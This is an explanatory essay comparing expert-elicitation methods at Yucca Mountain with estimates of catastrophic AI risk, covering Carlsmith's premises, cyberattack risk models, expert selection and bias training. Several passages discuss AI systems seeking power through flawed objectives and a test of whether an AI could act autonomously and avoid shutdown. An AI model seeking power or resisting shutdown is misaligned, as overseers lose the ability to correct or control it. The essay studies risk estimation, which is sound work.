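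The spatial model mattered because past eruptions cluster in Crater Flat, a basin near the repository. Some experts drew a boundary around the cluster and assumed a much lower rate outside it. Others used kernel smoothing, which spreads each past event over the surrounding area, raising the rate near the repository. For Alexander McBirney, this choice accounted for about half of the variance. Across the panel, though, the four types of spatial model gave means within a factor of two of each other. Switching every expert from the shortest to the longest maximum dike length changed the mean by only about 30%, so measuring more dikes would have achieved little.

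The AI surveys do not provide this information. LEAP's medians, for example, do not show whether the uncertainty lies mostly in how AI systems will behave, how people will use them or how well governments will react. The panellists' written reasons help, but nobody can calculate each source's share of the variance from them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to break the AI question into parts is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which circulated in April 2021 and was released as a paper in 2022. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, such as science or persuasion, and can make and carry out plans with a good understanding of the world. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that flawed objectives would lead such systems to take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six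 premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
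| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

These numbers are one person's judgments, and Carlsmith presented them as rough. The breakdown into premises is more useful than the total, because two people who disagree about the risk can use it to find which premise they disagree about. The premises also call for different expertise. Engineers might judge the first well and economists the second, while the fifth depends on how governments and armies would respond. The volcanic team would have asked for a probability distribution for each premise, and those distributions would show which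 premise contributed most to the uncertainty in the answer.

### Models of particular attacks

Since 2025, researchers have built models of narrower events that look much more like the volcanic study. Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, a research organisation, developed theirs for cyberattacks. It estimates

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

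The team first decides which attacks to model. It combines its lists of attackers, targets and methods into 560 possibilities, then narrows these using historical data and plausibility. For example, an amateur hacker is unlikely to attack a well-guarded defence target. The team then divides each attack into steps, such as gaining access to a network and installing malicious code. It uses incident reports and past cases to estimate a baseline for each step, which is the probability of success without AI.

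To estimate the effect of AI, the team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. It ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each one, it asks experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to succeed at this step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The answers become points on a curve, from which the analysts can read a probability for any model whose benchmark score they know. When a new model comes out, they only have to look up its score, at least until models solve nearly all the tasks and the benchmark can no longer tell them apart.

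The last stage combines the steps. Where an attacker must succeed at every step, the probabilities multiply. Where any one of several methods is enough, the formula is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by tricking an employee and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. The chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If the attacker then has a 50% chance of installing the malicious code, the attack has a 22% chance of succeeding. As in a performance assessment, the computer repeats this calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' distributions and produces a range of annual harm.

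In one direct check of their reviewers, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, in a field with many past cases. Experts can need up to a month of part-time work to estimate one model in full, so the team is also testing AI systems as substitutes for some of the experts.

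Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. The network estimates whether the cyber threat from AI has crossed a limit that would trigger a regulatory response, and includes defenders' countermeasures as well as attackers' abilities. Its main drawback is the number of judgments it needs. A variable that depends on several others needs a separate probability for each combination of their values, so the total can grow exponentially.

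None of these models estimates the probability of human extinction. Murray and colleagues intend theirs to apply to loss of control over AI as well as misuse, but admit that there is no baseline for loss of control. The models are most convincing where there is a long record of past attacks, and there they estimate harm in dollars per year.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

A long list of premises can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 50% multiply to less than 2%. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and argued that he had about a 2% chance of winning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%, and they forget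 that a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably more likely to clear the next.

The psychological worry is serious because small errors in the same direction compound, although one successful candidate does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable. If Carlsmith had set the probability of each premise ten percentage points higher (and the last at 100%), the result would have been about 13% instead of 5%. If he had set each ten points lower, it would have been 1.6%.

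If each probability is right given the earlier premises, their product is right too. The direction of the error also depends on which outcome the analyst breaks into parts. Suppose a safety analyst lists six safeguards that must all hold to prevent a disaster and, reluctant to be too sure of anything, gives each a 90% chance of holding. The chance that at least one fails is then 47%, so here the same reluctance makes the disaster look more likely.

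A direct guess at the final probability isn't a reliable standard for judging the chain either. In the AI Impacts survey described earlier, respondents gave a higher median to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI in general. It makes sense to ask experts for both the probability of each premise and a direct estimate. If an expert's premise probabilities multiply to 5% but their direct estimate is 20%, an interviewer can show them both numbers and ask which premise looks too low, or whether the direct estimate includes a route the premises leave out.

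### Missing routes

A chain of premises describes one route to a catastrophe, but the total risk includes every route. Carlsmith's premises cover AI systems that seek power because of flaws in their objectives. His 5% estimate therefore leaves out other routes, such as a war in which people use AI weapons as intended, and is not an estimate of the total risk.

Models with several scenarios have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help compare two safeguards, but it cannot show a regulator that the risk is below a limit.

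A standard way to allow for this is to add a "leak" term to the formula for alternative methods of attack. The leak is the probability that the event happens in some way nobody has modelled. In the invented attack above, a leak of 10% would raise the chance of getting in from 44% to about 50%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters but set it to zero for simplicity, arguing that unprecedented kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Setting it to zero may be reasonable for cybercrime next year, but it would be hard to defend in an estimate for 2100.

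They also expect to understate the risk from very large, rare disasters, because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values and leave out extreme cases. They recommend modelling such disasters separately. Anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe would have to do this first.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) writes the total risk from the most advanced AI as the sum of three random processes, one for each type of event. This keeps the types separate instead of combining them in a single chain, but someone still has to estimate the numbers for each one.

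The volcanic panel faced a similar difficulty, since erosion or sediment might hide traces of past events. The analysts gave these hidden events their own fork in the logic tree. George Thompson gave equal weight to there being no hidden events and to there being as many as geologists had already found. George Walker allowed for up to four times as many. For both, hidden events became one of the largest sources of uncertainty. Michael Sheridan added a different kind of route, the possibility that the most recent event at a nearby volcano, Lathrop Wells, had not finished and might still produce another dike.

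AI experts would have less evidence than the geologists had. But leaving out "routes that we have not described" amounts to estimating their probability at zero, whereas a separate estimate would at least let readers see and question each expert's guess.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The number of pairs of parameters whose links analysts may need to model grows quickly, from 10 pairs with 5 parameters to 45 with 10.

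Ignoring links between steps can badly understate the risk. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to be good at all four steps of an attack or bad at all four. Each step succeeds 90% of the time if AI is good and 10% if it is bad, which averages to 50%. Multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. The right answer is about 33%, because all four steps succeed 66% of the time if AI is good at them and almost never if it is bad.

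The expert could get the right answer by estimating each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded. Success at the first step is evidence that AI is good at attacks, so the probabilities should rise from 50% to 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 33%. An expert who answers 50% for every step has also made the error that Yudkowsky describes, so organisers should make sure that people assume the earlier steps succeeded when they answer.

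Carlsmith's premises have this conditional form, and so do the steps in Murray and colleagues' model. Their benchmark question also helps, because it fixes how capable the AI is before asking about each step. They acknowledge that the model still omits some dependencies, such as the one between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers. Easier attacks would presumably tempt more people to try.

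The volcanic trees dealt with dependence mainly through the order of the forks. The number of past events depends on which period and region one counts, so the fork for the number of events came last. The geologists could also treat the volcanic rate as practically constant for the next 10,000 years, because such rates change over millions of years. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, while most AI risk models describe a single moment. A model could include these changes but would need many more parameters.

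### How many parts?

Dividing a question into smaller parts does not always improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues say narrow questions are easier to answer, easier to match to a benchmark and better at showing where a defence would help most. But they note that an expert who estimates whether a government's hackers could break into a network draws on knowledge of many methods at once, and if the organisers divide that question by method, they will miss some. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer, so combining their answers can produce a scenario that none of them had in mind. The team stops dividing a question when it expects further division to add more error than it removes.

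Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical of very detailed models because detail can give a false sense of accuracy where the data are poor. They thought a simpler model that gets the order of magnitude right might be more useful. The volcanic experts usually gave weights in tenths unless they had grounds for finer ones.

Workshop participants also largely agreed that AI risk needs several models instead of one. If models built on different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in those answers should rise. If they don't, comparing them shows which assumptions matter. Even models that disagree about the size of a risk may agree about which safeguard would reduce it most. The logic trees similarly placed rival spatial models side by side. Jackson and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who weight each model by its past accuracy. Nobody can do that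 yet for models of AI catastrophe, so the weights would have to come from experts' judgment, as they did at Yucca Mountain.

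## Choosing the experts and disclosing their interests

The weights on a logic tree come from particular people, so the NRC staff set criteria for choosing them. Kotra and colleagues wanted subject-matter experts who:

- have the necessary knowledge
- have shown that they can apply it
- represent a wide range of independent opinions and approaches
- are willing to have their names published with their judgments
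- are willing to disclose all potential conflicts of interest publicly

Organisers can judge what candidates know from their degrees, publications and awards, and how well they can apply it from their past research, consulting and earlier elicitations. Kotra and colleagues also valued people who could consider evidence against their own views, though they admitted that this is hard to measure. They thought some knowledge of statistics would help but did not want organisers to select for it.

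They suggested asking outsiders, including scientific academies, professional societies, state agencies and public interest groups, to nominate candidates. An agency that draws up its own list may choose mostly people it already knows.

### The dispute over DOE's own experts

Critics complained that the US Department of Energy (DOE) relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors, with little or no outside review. From 1990 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal body that reviews DOE's technical work, raised concerns about bias and conflicts of interest in DOE's plans for expert judgment. So did the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The Board recommended balanced panels that included people from outside the programme, and called for a workshop on expert judgment, which took place in November 1992.

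The NRC staff agreed that conflicts of interest damaged an elicitation's credibility. They counted financial and professional gain, an employer's influence and the promotion of a social or political agenda as conflicts. But they did not want to ban experts who had them, because that could deprive a panel of crucial information. The waste programme was small, some subjects had few experts, and most of those had probably already worked for one of the interested parties.

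Kotra and colleagues therefore asked for disclosure and balance. Each expert would describe any potential conflict in writing, for the record. The organisers would balance people with conflicts against others, and tell the whole panel about each conflict and the reasoning of the person who had it. DOE could still put its own staff on a panel. (At WIPP, the EPA's regulation went further and limited the proportion of DOE insiders.)

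Disclosing experts' interests helps readers only if they can also see each expert's estimate. If three of ten experts have a conflict of interest, readers who know which estimates are theirs can compare them with the other seven. Readers cannot make that comparison if they see only the average.

### Ten volcanologists

For the volcanic study, the organisers asked 22 earth scientists for nominations. Fourteen replied, and their nominations, with a few names added by the organisers, made a list of more than 70. According to *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the organisers looked for a strong publication record, experience of similar volcanic regions, and a mix of specialisms and employers. They wanted some people who had worked in the area and some who had not. They also told the experts to speak for themselves and not for their employers.

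They invited 17 people, and ten accepted. Four were too busy, and three, including people from the NRC's research contractor and the University of Nevada, declined because of possible conflicts of interest. Some people whose conflicts kept them off the panel presented their work at its workshops, so the panel could use their knowledge without including their probabilities.

Five of the ten experts came from universities, two from the US Geological Survey (USGS), and one each from a private research institute, a consultancy and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nearly all were new to the Yucca Mountain data. The exception was Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos, who had started the volcanic hazard studies there in 1979, developed the method for estimating the probability, and directed DOE's volcanism project until 1994. Conflicts of interest thus kept out people linked to the regulator, but Crowe, the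 person most closely associated with DOE's earlier estimates, took part. Letting experts decide for themselves whether they have a conflict can exclude the most scrupulous ones. The organising team included two DOE employees, one of whom helped select the experts.

The panel also had a less visible weakness in the academic ties between its members. The biographies in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* show that four of the ten had doctorates from Stanford. Three finished between 1965 and 1968, when the fourth, George Thompson, was teaching there. Two of the three, Wendell Duffield and Mel Kuntz, had also attended the same undergraduate college and worked for the USGS. Crowe had a doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where another panellist, Richard Fisher, was on the faculty. The organisers had balanced the panel by specialism and employer,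 and their published criteria did not mention where people had trained. The NRC's final guidance, which does mention training, came out five months after their report.

These links do not prove that the panel was biased. When the organisers asked them at the last workshop, the experts said their views reasonably represented those of the wider informed community, and they saw no systematic bias. But a panel can't easily notice assumptions that all its members share. The analysts also examined how much the result changes with the panel's membership, which is a better check.

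### Six teams and seven individuals

The earthquake study was larger, and *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement* (2001) describes it as probably the most comprehensive analysis of ground-shaking hazard ever conducted. It covered two questions that required different kinds of panel.

The first was where earthquakes would start, how large and frequent they would be, and how far the faults would slip. This needed specialists in prehistoric earthquakes, regional geology and seismology. Wong and Stepp (1998), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses for Fault Displacement and Vibratory Ground Motion*, describe how the organisers formed six teams of three, with one person from each specialism, and assigned people to teams at random, which prevented anyone from grouping allies together. Each team answered as if it were a single expert, but could give several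 weighted alternatives instead of agreeing on one estimate.

The second question was how strongly the ground would shake in an earthquake of a given size and distance. Seven people answered it individually. The organisers had decided they needed at least six for enough diversity. They chose people who knew the two main methods, which were fitting curves to recorded earthquakes and simulating earthquakes on a computer.

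The organisers drew up the list of candidates themselves, without writing to outsiders as was done for the volcanic study. Five people they first invited to join the teams declined because of their schedules or perceived conflicts. Every expert who took part completed a conflict-of-interest statement, and the organisers excluded nobody because of one. Yet nine of the 25 experts worked for organisations that helped run the study, six of them for the USGS and three for two consulting firms. Wong and Stepp list every expert's employer, so readers can check the count.

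### What another expert adds

Kotra and colleagues warned against choosing experts with similar education and experience, because they are likely to make similar assumptions. Statisticians call this expert dependence. Suppose that n experts make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

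n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones. A panel of 272, the size of MIT's Delphi study, is worth 3.3, and adding more people would barely improve it. But ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 5.3. A small panel from varied backgrounds can therefore be more accurate than a huge one whose members think alike.

Nobody can directly measure the correlation between experts' errors about AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answer. A large panel is still useful for showing how much opinion varies, but its size is weak evidence that its average is accurate.

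### Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe

Today's AI panels meet the NRC's criterion of knowledge for only part of the question. MIT's entry requirements, and the publication records used to select people for surveys of AI researchers, show that respondents know about AI, but not that they know how an epidemic spreads or how governments behave in a crisis. A forecast of mass deaths depends on both. The volcanologists estimated only how often magma would reach the repository, and other specialists estimated the doses.

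Superforecasters, by contrast, have shown that they can forecast, but usually not that they know the subject. The example of the volcanic panel partly supports including them, since most of its members had to learn about Yucca Mountain from the data, workshops and field trips. But those members were already experts on volcanoes, so they had much less to learn than superforecasters would.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a far lower probability than the AI specialists did, but in LEAP's 2026 survey they gave a much smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did. The two exercises were four years apart and used different questions, but superforecasters may doubt that a serious accident would grow into a global disaster. If so, organisers could learn more by asking each group how disasters escalate than by comparing their final probabilities.

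The tournament's mix of specialists and superforecasters comes closest to the NRC's criterion of diverse, independent opinion. MIT's panel came from 37 countries, but geographic diversity doesn't guarantee independent opinions, since people in different countries may have read the same few papers. The superforecasters' opinions aren't fully independent either, because many of them know one another.

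### Who answers

Many people who study catastrophic risk from AI chose the subject because they already thought the danger was serious, whereas people do not become volcanologists because they expect magma to reach a nuclear waste repository. A panel of AI risk specialists is therefore partly selected for that belief. Replacing them with AI engineers does not solve the problem, because people who think AI is likely to be disastrous may be less willing to build it.

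MIT's procedure let people select themselves at several points. About 40% of the panellists joined through the public form or professional networks rather than by direct invitation. The panellists then chose which risks to rate, so many of the ratings for each risk probably came from people who had chosen to study it.

An invented example shows how much the 83% who did not answer the 2022 survey of AI researchers could matter. Suppose those who replied gave an average probability of 10%. If the others would have averaged 2%, the average for everyone would be

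0.17 × 10% + 0.83 × 2% ≈ 3.4%

If they would have averaged 20%, it would be about 18%. The organisers cannot tell from the replies alone which is closer. They could press a random sample of the people who did not reply to answer one short question, and then compare the results.

The volcanic study also lost seven of the 17 people it invited, but the organisers spoke to each of the seven and recorded why they declined. They could do this because they needed only ten experts. If the experts who dropped out of the tournament were mostly the sceptical or busy ones, that would skew its final medians.

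### Interests and anonymity

The NRC staff's definition of a conflict of interest would cover many people on an AI panel. An employee or shareholder of an AI company may gain if the public believes its products are safe, but also if investors believe they are extremely powerful, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. A researcher whose salary comes from donors worried about AI catastrophe has a professional interest in the risk being high, while a professor who has spent years calling the danger science fiction has an interest in it being low.

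The NRC's argument about a small field applies to some parts of the question. If a panel must judge how soon companies could build a particular kind of system, the best-informed people probably work for those companies, and excluding them would lose knowledge that outsiders cannot easily replace. Many people outside the companies understand wars, electricity grids or regulation, so organisers could leave company employees off the panels for those parts. They could also follow the volcanic study and have employees present evidence to a panel without giving probabilities.

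LEAP describes its experts with labels such as "computer scientist" or "economist", which do not reveal interests such as a job at an AI company or shares in one. MIT's entry requirements also covered people's experience but not their interests. Organisers could ask experts about their employers, shareholdings, funders and past public statements, and publish the median forecast for each group. This would take little work and would show whether people with a stake in the answer forecast differently.

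The NRC's criterion that experts be willing to have their names published with their judgments is harder to meet. Each volcanologist signed a written account of his estimates, so critics knew whose reasoning they were disputing. MIT's panellists answered anonymously so that nobody would defer to a famous colleague. Anonymity may also make answers more honest. An AI company's employee might get into trouble at work for publicly giving a 30% chance of catastrophe, and could give a lower number or decline to take part to avoid this.

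Organisers could publish each expert's answers, reasons and interests anonymously, and let an independent auditor check the identities. Outsiders could then examine the reasoning and look for bias. But so few people work on the most advanced AI systems that an employer and a job title might be enough to identify someone.

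## Training, debate and interviews to reduce bias

Kotra and colleagues distinguished two reasons why even a knowledgeable expert can give a poor probability. Motivational bias occurs when experts have a vested interest in the answer and distort it, knowingly or not. Cognitive bias occurs when experts fail to take in or combine the available evidence properly. Organisers can reduce motivational bias by choosing the panel carefully and warning its members about it. Cognitive bias is harder to reduce because it comes partly from the long experience that makes experts worth consulting. Someone who has solved many similar problems may settle on a familiar solution without checking how the new problem differs.

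Overconfidence is a cognitive bias in which people are more certain than their evidence justifies. For example, physicists who measured the speed of light and other constants tended to publish error ranges that were too narrow.

Anchoring means starting from one number and adjusting it too little. A hydrologist whose first thought is 5 millimetres of seepage a year might give a range of 4 to 6, even if the evidence allows anything from 1 to 20.

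Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A geologist who has just visited an erupting volcano may overestimate the chance of an eruption elsewhere.

### Preparing and interviewing an expert

Kotra and colleagues wanted experts to practise before giving any answers that counted. Trainers often use almanac questions, which ask for facts that few people know exactly, such as the length of a river. Each person gives a range that they are 98% sure contains the answer. Over 50 questions, about one answer should fall outside its range, but most people find that many more do. The organisers of the NRC's reactor study, NUREG-1150, gave their scientists and engineers this type of exercise to show them their overconfidence.

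Training also covered how the performance assessment would use the experts' answers and how to explain the reasoning and assumptions behind a probability. Kotra and colleagues recommended a rehearsal for the interviewers too.

They also wanted the normative expert to confront each specialist with contrary evidence, citing a 1990 book in which Granger Morgan and Max Henrion argued that experts are most overconfident when they do not examine the evidence for other views. For instance, if a volcanologist thinks a volcanic field is dying out, the interviewer might ask how that fits with its most recent eruption.

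To limit anchoring, the interviewer asks about extreme values before central ones. An expert who starts with a best guess may set the extremes too close to it. A hydrologist, for example, would first give the amount of seepage that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, then the amount that has a 99% chance of being exceeded, and then a best guess.

Kotra and colleagues wanted the normative experts and generalists to attend every private interview, ask each expert the same questions, and keep notes, a transcript or a recording. Winkler and colleagues saw an advantage in individual answers, because one or two people can dominate a group. Afterwards the team shows the experts their answers as numbers and graphs and checks for mistakes. Readers can tell from the written reasons for any revision whether it came from new evidence or pressure from colleagues.

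### Eighteen months with the volcanic panel

The volcanic study for Yucca Mountain put these techniques into a longer programme of discussion, which took about 18 months. According to *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the main stages were:

1. A workshop on data, where the experts listed the issues that mattered and the data they needed for each.
2. A one-day field trip to Crater Flat.
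3. A workshop on models, where researchers presented rival methods for predicting where and when volcanic events would happen.
4. A two-day field trip to younger volcanoes nearby, which the experts requested after the first trip.
5. A one-day informal meeting on probability models, because some of the experts wanted to understand them better.
6. A workshop with half a day of training in probability and bias, followed by presentations of competing interpretations.
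7. A private two-day interview with each expert.
8. A workshop where the experts presented their preliminary answers and questioned one another's.
9. Written revisions, followed by the final calculations.

The organisers told candidates to expect about 25 days of work, and many spent more. Before the interviews, the team spent a day rehearsing with Richard Smith, a team member qualified to sit on the panel. The rehearsal helped them order the questions. They then sent the experts a list of questions to think about, such as how they would define a volcanic event.

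The team took notes during the interviews so that the experts could concentrate on their answers. The organisers had concluded from previous projects that questionnaires, or asking experts to write up their own views afterwards, worked less well. Each expert then corrected and expanded the team's summary, which went through five drafts. Peter Morris, the normative expert, attended most of the interviews. In their final guidance, Kotra and colleagues expected the normative expert to attend every interview.

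Before the last workshop, each expert read the others' draft summaries. The organisers then showed the panel which judgments had the most effect on the result. One was the position of the eastern edge of the Crater Flat volcanic zone, which determined whether the repository lay inside a zone of high activity. The organisers strongly encouraged all ten experts to include their uncertainty about that edge. This was a sensible precaution against overconfidence, but through it the organisers also influenced the spread of the final estimates.

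### Proponents and evaluators

The volcanic study borrowed its rules for debate from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which reported in 1995. DOE, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute had sponsored the committee to write guidance on earthquake studies. Three committee members were on the volcanic study's team, including Kevin Coppersmith, who managed the study.

SSHAC gave the people in a debate different roles. A proponent argues for one model or interpretation, as scientists usually do in their own papers. An evaluator considers all the models, questions the proponents and gives each model a weight. A technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussion and combines the evaluations.

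One person could have more than one role. Michael Sheridan, for example, argued at a workshop for his own way of mapping volcanic fields, and Bruce Crowe defended the view that the Lathrop Wells volcano had formed in several episodes. But both had to act as evaluators when they gave their probabilities. An evaluator who favoured Crowe's interpretation might give it 70% weight and leave 30% for a single episode, whereas a proponent would have no reason to mention the single-episode possibility.

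SSHAC wanted a study to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold, so the evaluators were not trying to reach a consensus. If ten experts had settled on one compromise, readers would not have seen the range. The volcanic experts did not agree on exactly what counted as an event, and the organisers did not make them.

SSHAC allowed the integrator to give less weight to experts who would not stop acting as proponents, or to remove them from the panel. The volcanic study's organisers reported that they never had to do either.

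This goal is difficult to check. The "informed" community consists of everyone who would have the necessary expertise if they had studied the same data and attended the same debates, and most of them have not. The organisers asked the panel whether it represented that community, but acknowledged that the question was hypothetical. Still, Coppersmith reports in *Development of Volcanic Hazard Analysis Methodologies for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* that nuclear facilities across the US and in several other countries have since used the method. This suggests that regulators and operators find it useful, but does not show whether its probabilities are accurate.

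### Do these measures improve accuracy?

Participants generally speak well of such procedures. At the last workshop, the volcanic experts particularly praised the field trips and the training in estimating uncertainty. They also suggested holding a first elicitation early in the project to help them focus on the most important issues.

Researchers who work with their scientific opponents report similar benefits. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations. Personal conflicts were generally minor, and the projects most often led to a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. But the sample included only scholars who had finished their project, not those who gave up.

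None of this measures accuracy, and nobody will ever be able to check the volcanic panel's final estimate. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from experiments with questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

Winkler and colleagues reviewed this work in 1992. The usual test is to ask people for a range that should almost certainly contain the answer, then count the "surprises", or answers that fall outside it. In most of the experiments, people whose confidence matched their knowledge would have had surprises 2% of the time. Winkler and colleagues list results before and after training or feedback from experiments by four pairs of researchers: Alpert and Raiffa, Pickhardt and Wallace, Schaefer and Borcherding, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

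| Experiment | Surprises before | Surprises after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | 34% | 19% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, first result | 32% | 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, second result | 46% | 24% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, first result | 39% | 12% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, second result | 50% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | 41% | 40% |

Training usually helped, sometimes a lot, but never removed the bias. Even the best result, 6%, is three times what it should be. Schaefer and Borcherding's students improved the most, possibly because they received extensive feedback.

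There is good evidence that people judge their own accuracy better after considering why they might be wrong. In a 1980 experiment, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to list reasons for and against their answers. The participants' confidence then matched their accuracy more closely, and almost all of the improvement came from listing the reasons against.

Asking for extreme values first has weaker support. Selvidge found in a 1975 experiment that people did better when they gave the central values first. Winkler and colleagues reported this result but still recommended starting with the extremes. An organiser who is unsure could try both orders in the practice session.

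Most of the people in these experiments were students or other non-experts answering general-knowledge questions. Specialists do well when they make the same type of forecast repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. When Winkler and Allan Murphy checked 17,514 forecasts of rain and snow by professionals in Chicago, the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies almost perfectly.

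Feedback is less useful when there is little to learn from it. In a study of share prices in Stockholm, 72 people, including bankers and statisticians, received feedback over ten sessions and came to spread their probabilities more widely. But 69 of them would have scored better by always giving every possible outcome the same probability.

In a 2014 review, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Morgan, who co-wrote the 1990 book, recommended that organisers repeatedly test and refine their questions so that experts consider all the relevant evidence. Morgan also warned against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. Organisers can therefore cite experiments to justify training experts and having them consider contrary evidence, but they have to justify field trips and long debates mainly by the experts' need to understand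 the subject.

### Wording and anchors in AI estimates

In the public survey that accompanied the Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of extinction was about 750,000 times as high among people who answered in percentages as among people who answered in odds. But only the people who answered in odds saw examples of very rare events, so the difference could come from the odds, the examples or both.

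Availability may also have affected the AI Impacts survey, where respondents gave a higher probability when asked the narrower question about losing control of AI. Describing how a disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

Very small probabilities are especially hard to state. Alpert and Raiffa asked one group for a range with a 1% chance that the truth lay below it and a 1% chance that it lay above. They asked another group for a range with 0.1% in place of 1%. The truth should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time in the first group and 0.2% in the second, but it did so 46% and 40% of the time. If people treat one in 100 and one in 1,000 as roughly the same, the difference between one forecaster's 0.1% chance of extinction and another's 0.4% means little.

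The volcanic study mostly avoided this problem because its experts judged the separate parts and a computer calculated the tiny probability from them. Breaking an AI scenario into steps has the same advantage. Forecasters could also state their final answer as both a percentage and odds, next to a few familiar risks. An interviewer could then point out any mismatch.

The earlier estimates in the tournament's shared reading, most of them 5%, may have anchored participants. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others did not want to go above 10% because they saw it as the highest respectable answer. Another recalled that some members of their group, perhaps one in eight, had copied Carlsmith's list of premises and put in their own numbers. In that case, the anchor included his way of dividing up the question as well as a number.

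These are only recollections, and the final medians are mixed evidence of whether the list influenced the panel. The AI specialists' median for extinction was close to the figures on the list, but the superforecasters' median was far below most of them. Organisers could test for an effect by giving the list to a randomly chosen half of the panel and comparing the two halves' estimates. A simpler precaution is to collect everyone's first estimate before showing them anyone else's. MIT's Delphi study did this, showing panellists one another's ratings only after the first round.

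Online surveys can also use the most successful technique from Koriat's experiment. They could ask, below each probability, for the strongest reason it might be too high and the strongest reason it might be too low.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute held a more intensive debate about AI, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024). The institute recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI was very unlikely and 11 who were concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

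"Existential catastrophe" meant that humanity died out or suffered a collapse, starting before 2100, from which it did not recover for at least a million years. A collapse counted if annual world output stayed below $1 trillion or the population stayed below 1 million. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost power to AI.

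Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Much of the discussion was about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, and how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. They also disagreed about whether it would be hard for a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

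| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The final medians still differed by a factor of about 170, and the debate itself may have had little to do with the changes in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

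Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had not listened to each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but they disagreed about where to start. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others.

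The researchers mainly looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually available by 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems, would find that an AI could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

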